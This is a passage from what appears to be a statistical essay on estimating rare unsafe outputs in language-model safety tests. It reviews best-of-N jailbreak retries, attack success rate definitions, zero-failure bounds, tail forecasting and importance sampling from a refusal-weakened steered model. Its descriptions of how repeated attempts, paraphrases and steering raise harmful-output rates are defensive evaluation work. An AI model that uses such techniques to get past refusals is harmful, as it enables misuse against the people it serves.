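Extra runs may still be a good use of money if prompts are expensive. Suppose writing a prompt costs c times as much as running it once and judging the output. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

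m = √(c × prediction variance / data variance).

In the second pool the two variances are nearly equal, so with c = 100 the best choice is about ten runs per prompt. In the third pool, where prediction variance is zero, one run is always enough. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from a single run of each prompt, so a pilot test with a few runs per prompt is useful before she chooses the design.

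### Counting every run as a trial

Evaluators often run a whole test set with several random seeds (numbers that determine the software's random choices) and pool the results. Suppose 1,000 prompts, each run with five seeds, produce 100 unsafe outputs in total. A Wilson interval that treats the 5,000 outputs as independent trials runs from 1.65% to 2.43%, and the corresponding standard error is about 0.20 percentage points.

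If the prompts come from the second pool, the true standard error for new prompts is 0.34 points, and the interval labelled 95% covers the pool's failure rate only about 75% of the time. In the third pool, coverage is about 62%. For the fixed set of 1,000 prompts, the data variance doesn't matter, so the standard error in the second pool is 0.14 points and the Wilson interval is 1.4 times as wide as it should be. Ye described both errors in code-writing tests.

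The earlier formula for clusters applies here, with each prompt as a cluster of m outputs. The within-cluster correlation is the data variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.49 in the second pool. With five runs per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, so the 5,000 outputs give about as much information as 1,690 independent prompts.

To correct the interval for the failure rate on new prompts, the evaluator can average the runs for each prompt and compute the standard error from the 1,000 averages. This gives the clustered standard error, with prompts as the clusters. If there are too few failures for a normal approximation, the evaluator can use a hierarchical model instead. If prompts share templates, the evaluator also has to account for the templates, because averaging over runs doesn't make related prompts independent.

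### A posterior for each prompt

Longjohn and colleagues instead treat the benchmark as fixed and use repeated runs to give each prompt its own Beta posterior, based only on that prompt's runs. They then combine the posteriors into whatever summary the evaluator needs, such as the average probability, the lowest probability, or the number of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold.

Each posterior gives a probability that its prompt exceeds the threshold. The number of prompts above the threshold then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of independent 0/1 outcomes with unequal probabilities. The distribution of the average comes from drawing 10,000 values from each posterior and averaging across prompts within each draw.

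In one of two case studies, GPT-4o mini refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench under greedy decoding. The study then sampled 50 responses to each request at temperature 1.0, using a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for the probability of refusal. The most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one request had a very low refusal probability.

Some of the drop from 98 to 94 is due to the limited number of runs. If the model refuses a request all 50 times, the posterior is Beta(50.5, 0.5), which leaves a 2.3% probability that the true refusal rate is 95% or lower. So even if the model had refused 98 requests every time and never refused the other two, the most likely count would have been 96. With ten runs instead of 50, the most likely count would have been 68. An evaluator who reports such a count should compare it with the count that perfect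 results would give.

The method's interval applies only to these 100 requests under these settings. Longjohn and colleagues say that their conclusions don't extend beyond the prompts in the benchmark. In their other case study, they compared two models' responses to 80 prompts, with 50 runs each. The 95% credible interval for the average probability that a judge preferred the first model was 51–53%, but they estimated that this probability was at least 75% for 23 of the 80 prompts. Because the prompts varied so much, an interval for new prompts would have to be at least about three times as wide.

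Longjohn and colleagues also tried algorithms that use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next, picking the one whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about the threshold count. In the comparison of two models, the estimate was fairly stable after an average of 35 runs per prompt. When every prompt had the same number of runs, it was still changing after 50. The algorithms had no clear advantage on JailbreakBench, because most requests behaved alike. Pooling the outputs after allocating runs this way would distort the failure rate, because prompts with more runs would have more weight.

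### How separate priors inflate low rates

A separate uniform prior for each prompt adds an imaginary failure and an imaginary safe output per prompt, just as it did per cluster. After m runs per prompt with an average observed rate x, the average of the posterior means is

(mx + 1)/(m + 2),

however the failures are spread over the prompts. With 25 runs and an observed rate of 4%, this gives (1 + 1)/27, or 7.4%. Llewellyn and colleagues' test with nonexistent JavaScript packages had about that observed rate and that number of runs, so separate priors on its prompts would nearly double the estimate.

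Adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose 16 of 400 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the true rate for the set is 2%. With 25 runs per prompt, the estimate is 5.6%, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about 5.2% to 5.9%. More prompts would narrow this interval around the same wrong value. Reducing the bias to 0.1 percentage points would require about 960 runs per prompt.

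The Jeffreys prior halves the imaginary counts, but its estimate in this example is still 3.8%. Longjohn and colleagues chose that prior because they expected the model to refuse a given request either nearly always or nearly never. That is reasonable as a guess about the distribution's shape, but the prior also makes the two extremes equally likely. After 50 refusals in 50 runs, the estimated chance of a non-refusal is still 1%. That barely affects the number of requests above a threshold, but it would add about one percentage point to the estimated average failure rate of a well-behaved model.

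To estimate the average failure rate over a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator doesn't need a separate prior for each prompt. The observed rate is unbiased, and she can estimate its sampling error from the variation between runs of the same prompt. If she wants an estimate for each prompt, she can fit a hierarchical model, which uses the low failure rates on most other prompts to inform each estimate.

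### What repeated runs reveal

Two papers by Keita Broadwater test how much evaluators miss when they run each prompt only a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts on four models, taking five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The first evaluation ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate ordinary benchmark practice, and the second ran it 100 times. GPT-4o mini judged the outputs.

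Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that on all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 runs than after three. In three runs, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, but some of those prompts failed intermittently over more runs. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three runs, but only a 13% chance of passing 100. The models also sometimes alternated between refusing and complying at temperature 0, where the output is supposed to be the same every time, so evaluators can't assume that setting the temperature to 0 makes every prompt's failure probability 0 or 1.

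Broadwater concludes in the shorter paper that evaluation with few runs per prompt systematically underestimates the failure rate. This is true of the share of prompts that can fail, but not of the average failure rate. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 2% chance of failing in a single run, so the observed average over prompts is an unbiased estimate with any number of runs. The estimate may be too low in a particular test if the rare failures don't occur, but it will be too high in other tests.

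The fuller paper's main comparison seems to contradict this, but it uses two measures that count failures differently. With three runs, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. A response that neither refuses nor provides harmful content earns half a point in the score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Such responses made up 14% of Gemma's outputs. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the 100-run results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, still well below their three-run scores.

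The remaining gap of about ten points for Gemma is too large to be sampling error. The prompts and temperature were the same, and three runs of 90 prompts would give a standard error of less than two points. Something other than the number of runs must have differed between the two evaluations, so the comparison isn't good evidence that repeated runs reveal a higher average failure rate. The shorter paper found average failure rates of roughly 7–11% for three models and 32% for the fourth with only three runs per prompt.

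Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. This helps when measuring a fixed set of prompts, but the rate for new prompts remains uncertain. The standard error of Gemma's 19.5% failure rate would be 0.4 points if all 9,000 of its outputs were independent, but 4.2 points if each prompt either always failed or never failed. To compare temperatures, Broadwater computed the intervals by resampling whole prompts, which correctly includes the variation between prompts.

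### Attackers who retry

So far, a failure rate has described one attempt. An attacker can send the same request many times and needs only one unsafe output. If every request succeeded with the same probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 2% and N = 100, the formula gives 87%. This is too high if requests have different failure rates and p is their average, because an easy request counts only once however many attempts succeed, and a very hard one may produce no unsafe output in all N attempts. The table gives the share of requests with at least one unsafe output for four groups of requests, each with an average failure rate of 2% per attempt.

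| Failure rates of the requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Rates follow Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 2% | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| 4% of requests fail half the time, the rest never | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% of requests always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The second row uses a formula from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution. For Beta(a, b), the probability that a randomly chosen request resists N attempts is

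b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

The probability that all N attempts fail is the probability of drawing N white balls in a row from Pólya's urn. With a = 0.1 and b = 4.9, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1/5, or 2%. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.1/6, or 1.7%, because a refusal is evidence that the request is a harder one. After 99 refusals, the chance of success on the next attempt is below 0.1%. Multiplying the failure probabilities for 100 attempts gives a 73% chance that they all fail, and so a 27% chance of at least one unsafe output.

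After a large number N of attempts per request, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded is approximately proportional to N⁻ᵃ. With a = 0.1, every tenfold increase in attempts reduces this share by about a fifth. When a is small, many requests have success probabilities very close to zero, so the overall success rate rises slowly. Two attacks with the same success rate on one attempt can therefore have very different success rates after a thousand.

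Feng and colleagues estimate a and b from n runs of each request by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. They could then put these values directly into the formula, but another version usually gave better predictions. It starts from Sₙ, the observed share of requests with at least one success in n attempts, and uses a only to extrapolate:

predicted share for N attempts = 1 − (1 − Sₙ)(n/N)ᵃ.

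They tested this version on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 runs per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average absolute error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was about six points.

The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It estimates a separate success probability p for each request and substitutes it into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If a request succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will produce no successes, in which case the method predicts that the request will never succeed. Its actual chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63%. The method therefore underestimates success, unlike a single pooled p, which overestimates it.

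SABER mostly erred in the unsafe direction, with nine of its 12 predictions below the observed rate. The observed rates ranged from 72% to 100%, so the experiment provides good evidence about attacks that usually work eventually but little about models that resist almost everything. The method also needs a fair number of requests to be accurate. In a separate comparison, the average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

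The paper's interval for the predicted share includes uncertainty about a but not about Sₙ. For new requests, the omitted uncertainty can be large. If 70% of 159 requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, the standard error of that share is 3.6 percentage points before any extrapolation.

A single Beta distribution can also fit poorly when the data have two separate peaks, such as one for vulnerable requests and one for requests the attack can't break. In the table's third row, the attack succeeds half the time on 4% of requests and never on the rest. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance predicts that the attack will succeed on 14% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4%. The Beta formula approaches 100% as attempts increase for any positive a, so it can't represent requests on which the attack never succeeds.

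If the evaluator has run each request at least N times, she doesn't need a Beta distribution. For a request with k unsafe outputs in n runs, she can calculate the chance that N runs chosen from the n would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − k, N)/C(n, N).

If two of a prompt's 100 runs produce unsafe outputs, the estimated chance of at least one unsafe output in ten attempts is 19%. Averaging such estimates across prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the share of prompts that produce an unsafe output within N attempts. For failures too rare to appear in any run, evaluators have used extreme-value forecasts.

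All these calculations assume that attempts are independent once the request's success probability is fixed. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the calculations predict.

### Attempts and requests

Papers use "attack success rate" both for the chance that one attempt succeeds and for the share of requests that succeed at least once in many attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing the two is like comparing a two-year survival rate for one treatment with a three-year rate for another. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two rates comparable.

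One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request for the first attack and selected the one most likely to count as a success, but they generated only one response to each request for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference in attempts might explain most of the gap between the attacks.

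Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. Under most settings, about 20% of responses succeeded, and this rate changed little except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a slightly higher one. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but a small increase from near zero makes at least one success much more likely over 49 attempts.

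They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of that model, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% with roughly 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, researchers can't attribute a high success rate over many attempts to a jailbreak until they have compared it with repeating the original request.

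The ranking of two attacks can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Both rankings are correct, and a developer should choose the number of attempts based on how many an attacker could make.

A third definition counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attributed it to randomness in the judge. Some of their results come from only ten prompts. They describe the single-verdict rate as inflated. The stricter rule is biased downward, because a judge that correctly labels a harmful response 90% of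 the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

An evaluator who has chosen N can still use an ordinary Beta posterior for the share of requests that produce at least one unsafe output in N attempts. Suppose she draws 100 requests at random and makes 100 attempts at each, and 27 requests produce at least one unsafe output. Each request counts as one trial, so the sample size is 100, even though the model has produced 10,000 outputs. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(28, 74), and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 36%.

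## What can a test with few or no failures show?

A model with good safety training may produce no unsafe outputs in a test. The observed failure rate is then 0%, and the useful result is an upper bound on the true rate. This bound depends on the number of prompts and on the prior, which matters far more here than in the running example with 8 failures.

### The bound after no failures

After n safe outputs, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, n + 1), with density (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ. Integrating from u to 1 gives the probability that the failure rate θ exceeds u:

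P(θ > u) = (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹.

Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/(n + 1). This is almost the same as the rule of three, a common shortcut that puts the bound at 3/n. The rule approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, the failure rate at which n safe outputs in a row have a probability of exactly 5%. With 300 prompts and no failures, the bound is 0.990% under the uniform prior, 0.994% under Clopper-Pearson and 1% under the rule of three.

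A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 exchangeable prompts from the target population and no failures. If the prompts are related, the design effect raises that number. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 prompts, and two raise it to about 630,000.

A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, will still fail such a test 78% of the time, because 300,000 prompts will produce at least one failure that often. An evaluator who can run only the minimum number of prompts should therefore expect an inconclusive result unless the model is much safer than the limit requires.

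### How much the prior matters

With 8 failures in 400 prompts, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper end of the interval from 3.89% to 3.74%. With no failures in 300 prompts, the same change lowers the one-sided upper bound from 0.99% to 0.64%. The table adds a third prior, Beta(0.1, 4.9), and gives each posterior's probability that further prompts from the same population will all be safe.

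| Prior | Prior probability of a rate below 0.1% | 95% upper bound after 300 safe outputs | Next 300 outputs all safe | Next million outputs all safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 0.99% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 2% | 0.64% | 71% | 1.7% |
| Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 61% | 0.19% | 93% | 44% |

The third prior puts most of its probability on very low failure rates, although its mean of 2% doesn't look especially optimistic. 300 safe outputs are a weak test of rates that low. Every row uses the same data, but the chance of a million safe outputs varies by a factor of more than a thousand.

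Each failure reduces the influence of the prior. With one failure in 300 prompts, the uniform and Jeffreys bounds are 1.57% and 1.30%, and with three failures they are 2.56% and 2.33%.

One reason to prefer the uniform prior for this bound is its coverage. If the true rate is 0.65%, about 14% of tests with 300 prompts have no failures, and in those tests the Jeffreys bound of 0.64% is too low, so its coverage at that rate is 86%. If the true rate is 0.2%, 55% of tests have no failures, and in those tests the bound from the Beta(0.1, 4.9) prior is too low. The uniform prior's upper bound has coverage that is at worst very slightly below 95% at any low rate, because it nearly coincides with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

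### Why the two-sided interval fails

The usual two-sided 95% interval had zero coverage in the earlier case of 400 prompts and a true rate of 0.005%, because its lower end was above that rate even with no failures. With no failures in 100 prompts and a uniform prior, the interval runs from 0.025% to 3.59%, so coverage is also zero at a true rate of 0.01%.

When a test has no failures, the interval's lower limit comes entirely from the prior, because the test gives no evidence against a rate of zero. The Jeffreys prior reduces this limit to about 0.0005%, which restores coverage when the true failure rate is 0.01% but not when it is much lower. Reporting only an upper bound avoids the problem, and release decisions seldom need a lower limit.

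The evaluator should choose the one-sided bound before seeing the results. Suppose she plans a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided bound, 2.92%, whenever 100 prompts produce no failures. If the true rate is 3%, the bound falls below it in the 4.8% of tests with no failures, and the two-sided interval lies entirely above it in the 3.1% of tests with seven or more. Her coverage is therefore 92%, although each method used alone has coverage above 95% at that rate.

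### Patching a failure and starting again

A developer who finds a failure will usually fix it and test again. Discarding the earlier results and requiring a full run of safe outputs from the patched model assumes that the patch worked and had no side effects, so this approach is less cautious than it may seem.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997 for safety-critical software. The assessor keeps the earlier results and assumes that the fix did not change the failure rate. Suppose she requires a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 inputs correctly. With a uniform prior, she needs 4,602 inputs without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one has failed. If the failure occurs on input 1,000, she needs 8,229 more inputs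 under this rule, compared with 4,602 if she starts again.

The rule is too strict if a patch has removed the only fault. But it is a useful default for language models, because retraining a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave close variants working or change its behaviour on other prompts.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when they began to put software in aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

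They count hours instead of prompts and assume a constant failure rate λ with a Gamma prior, whose parameters are a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

For an observer who starts with no information, under a particular definition of that term, the chance of surviving a further time t after a time t₀ without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving as long again as the test has lasted is then 50%, which matches the uniform prior's prediction for the next 300 prompts. To reach a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the engineers would need 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years on a single machine.

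A strong prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. With a = 1, the prior median time to failure is b, and the posterior median after t₀ hours of testing without failure is b + t₀. Someone who wants a posterior median of 1,000,000 hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the observer starts from a uniform prior, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only about 92% after ten successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity between software projects.

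Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 after 40 failures, and testing had lasted 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054, and testing had lasted 70 times that long. This is probably because frequent faults show up early, while the remaining ones take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

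Their conclusion applies less severely to language models in one respect. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so collecting 300,000 outputs is practical, while 114,000 years of flight is not. Independent prompts drawn from the right population are scarcer than outputs.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Evaluators often have some evidence about a model before they test it, but seldom enough to justify a complete prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review conservative Bayesian inference, a method for this situation. The evaluator states only a few beliefs she can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

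Suppose an evaluator needs confidence that the failure rate is at most b. Her only prior belief is that, with probability c, the rate is at most ε, a stricter target than b. After n safe outputs, the likelihood of a rate θ is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls as θ rises. The worst prior therefore puts the probability c at ε, where the likelihood is lowest within the range she believes in. It puts the rest just above b, where the likelihood is highest among the unacceptable rates. Her confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

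c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ].

When b = 1%, ε = 0.1%, c = 50% and n = 300, the likelihoods are 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.741 and 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, so her confidence is at least 0.741/(0.741 + 0.049) = 93.8%. She would need 326 safe outputs to reach 95%, or 83 if c were 90% and 569 if c were 10%.

If ε equals b, the likelihoods cancel and her confidence stays at c however many prompts she runs. An evaluator who believes only that the rate is probably below 1% therefore cannot raise her worst-case confidence in that limit by testing, because the true rate might be just below or just above 1% and no practical test can distinguish the two. To raise it, she needs some reason to believe that the model's failure rate is well below the limit.

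For a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a target of 1 in a million, 95% confidence takes about 327,000 safe outputs if c, the prior confidence that the failure rate meets the target, is 50%, and 83,000 if c is 90%. Ruling out rare failures still takes many tests, but the method isolates the one belief that reduces the number needed, so a safety board can ask for the evidence behind it.

Salako and Muhammad measured how much of the uniform prior's optimism comes from details that an assessor may not believe. They kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of the failure rate: up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. To claim a 99% probability that the next 46 inputs will succeed, the assessor then needed 46,861 inputs without a failure, compared with 4,602 under the full uniform prior. Across the nine combinations of claims and ranges that they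 tried, the assessor needed between about 39,000 and 52,000.

In the 46,861 case, the worst prior puts 99.99% of its probability on a single failure rate of roughly 1 in 4,200. The uniform prior spreads the same probability over all rates above 1 in 10,000, and a short test rules out most of them. But a system with a failure rate of 1 in 4,200 has a 34% chance of processing 4,602 inputs without a failure. Few people would hold such a prior, and Salako and Muhammad don't claim that an assessor should. They use it to find which conclusions the stated beliefs support without further assumptions.

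If the evaluator in the 1% example sees a single failure, her worst-case confidence drops to zero. Her stated belief allows a prior that puts the whole probability c on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. To avoid this, she needs a further belief, such as a lower limit on the plausible rate. Salako and Muhammad show that any failure makes the worst-case probability of success on future inputs zero unless the assessor states probabilities for at least three ranges.

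### When the tests may be dependent

All these bounds assume independent outcomes given the failure rate. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the method to an assessor who has doubts about this. They use a model by Klotz in which each input fails with probability x overall, but with probability λ if the previous input failed. The probability of n successes in a row is

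(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the outcomes are independent and the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every outcome is the same as the one before, so the probability is 1 − x for any n. The assessor states how likely she thinks positive and negative dependence are, and the theorem gives her lowest justified confidence in the limit. If she is certain that outcomes are independent, the result is the same as that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

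Even a small prior probability that outputs are dependent can greatly reduce the confidence gained from a test with no failures. In the worked example with b = 1% and ε = 0.1%, suppose the worst prior moves 1% of its probability to a failure rate just above 1% with complete dependence between outputs. The rest of the prior is unchanged, including the 50% on an independent failure rate of 0.1%. After 300 safe outputs, confidence in the 1% limit is 91.6%, compared with 93.8% under the original prior. It peaks at about 96% after 600 safe outputs, then falls to 25% after 5,000.

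More good results eventually lower the evaluator's confidence because a run of 5,000 safe outputs has a probability of only 0.7% if failures are independent at a rate of 0.1%, but 99% if they are completely dependent at a rate of 1%. Salako and Zhao report the same effect and advise assessors to check, before testing, whether their prior confidence is high enough for good results to help. In this example, her confidence would stop falling if she could also justify some probability that the failure rate is far below 0.1%.

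The Klotz model suits systems in which one failure can affect the next input, such as an agent working through a long session. Separate prompts don't affect each other this way, so when they share a template, the clusters described earlier are a better model.

### Forecasts from the largest failure probabilities

A count of zero failures doesn't show how likely each prompt was to produce a failure, which an evaluator can sometimes estimate. Two prompts may both produce safe outputs in a test even if one fails once in 100 runs and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's failure probability and extrapolates from the largest ones.

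The researchers use the Gumbel-tail method, named after the limiting distribution it assumes. They convert each prompt's failure probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, it implies that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score becomes a straight line at high scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to rarer prompts.

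Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts have failure probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and one of those has a probability above 10⁻⁴. If these scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the top prompt's failure probability by 4/6. The top prompt in 10,000 should then have a failure probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Running each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably have produced no failures.

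For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. Jones and colleagues split the prompts at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per prompt.

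When forecasting the highest probability in a deployment set, the Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 100 on average. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit. These forecasts are useful evidence about whether a problem is likely to appear at scale, but they are too imprecise to support a numerical limit on the failure rate.

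The researchers also forecast the share of prompts above a given failure probability when at most a tiny share of the evaluation prompts had reached it. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the normal fit. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts of the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment would contain the fixed sentence had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

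A fixed sentence is a poor substitute for harmful output in general, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs per prompt and checked for a key term anywhere in the response. Their method's average error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders for simply using the highest value from the evaluation set. The probabilities in this experiment were much larger, though. When the highest probability rose above 50% only in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

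In every experiment, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails, for instance because attackers adapt to the model. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, whereas a released model may receive billions of prompts. The forecasts have no intervals, so an evaluator can't check their calibration in the sense used for Beta posteriors.

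### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The forecasts need accurate failure probabilities for individual prompts, and running each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by using importance sampling. The method draws outputs from an altered model that produces unsafe ones more often, then corrects for the alteration.

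Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives output y to a prompt, and q(y) the probability under the altered model. With k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(yⱼ) × p(yⱼ)/q(yⱼ),

where h is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. An unsafe output that the altered model produces 2,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, provided the altered model can produce every unsafe output that the original can.

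Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 runs and the altered one fails once in five. In 500 runs, the original model has a 95% chance of producing no failures, while the altered model would produce about 100. If each failure had a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 9%. Reaching that precision with the original model would take 1.25 million runs. In practice the weights are very unequal, so a few outputs can dominate the estimate and the gain is much smaller.

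Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between a model's layers while it runs. Weakening the component associated with refusals makes harmful answers common without retraining. But a heavily steered model also produces harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and these contribute little to the estimate. They therefore blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They use a subset of the prompts to choose the settings that should give the lowest variance.

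Tests of the method used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five open-weight models. Direct sampling found harmful answers that a single run missed. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 random outputs per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Importance sampling gave estimates close to those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

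The evidence for this accuracy is strongest at failure probabilities well above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 direct samples have a 37% chance of containing no failures, so the benchmark estimate is unreliable. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible amount of direct sampling could check them. Estimates this small could be much too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

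Small changes in wording had large effects on the failure estimates. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases for each of 309 of the requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

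Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the risk from unseen prompts. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with failure probabilities of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions were close to the simulated deployment results. This was an easy test, because both parts contained paraphrases of the same requests. With 25 paraphrases per request, the chance that none of them fell in the evaluation part is about 1 in 7,500. The result is good evidence about new wordings of known requests, but not about new requests, which a split by request would have tested. The formula also predicts no risk when τ is above the highest probability in the evaluation set, because F(τ) is then 1, whereas the Gumbel-tail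 method can extrapolate beyond that probability.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

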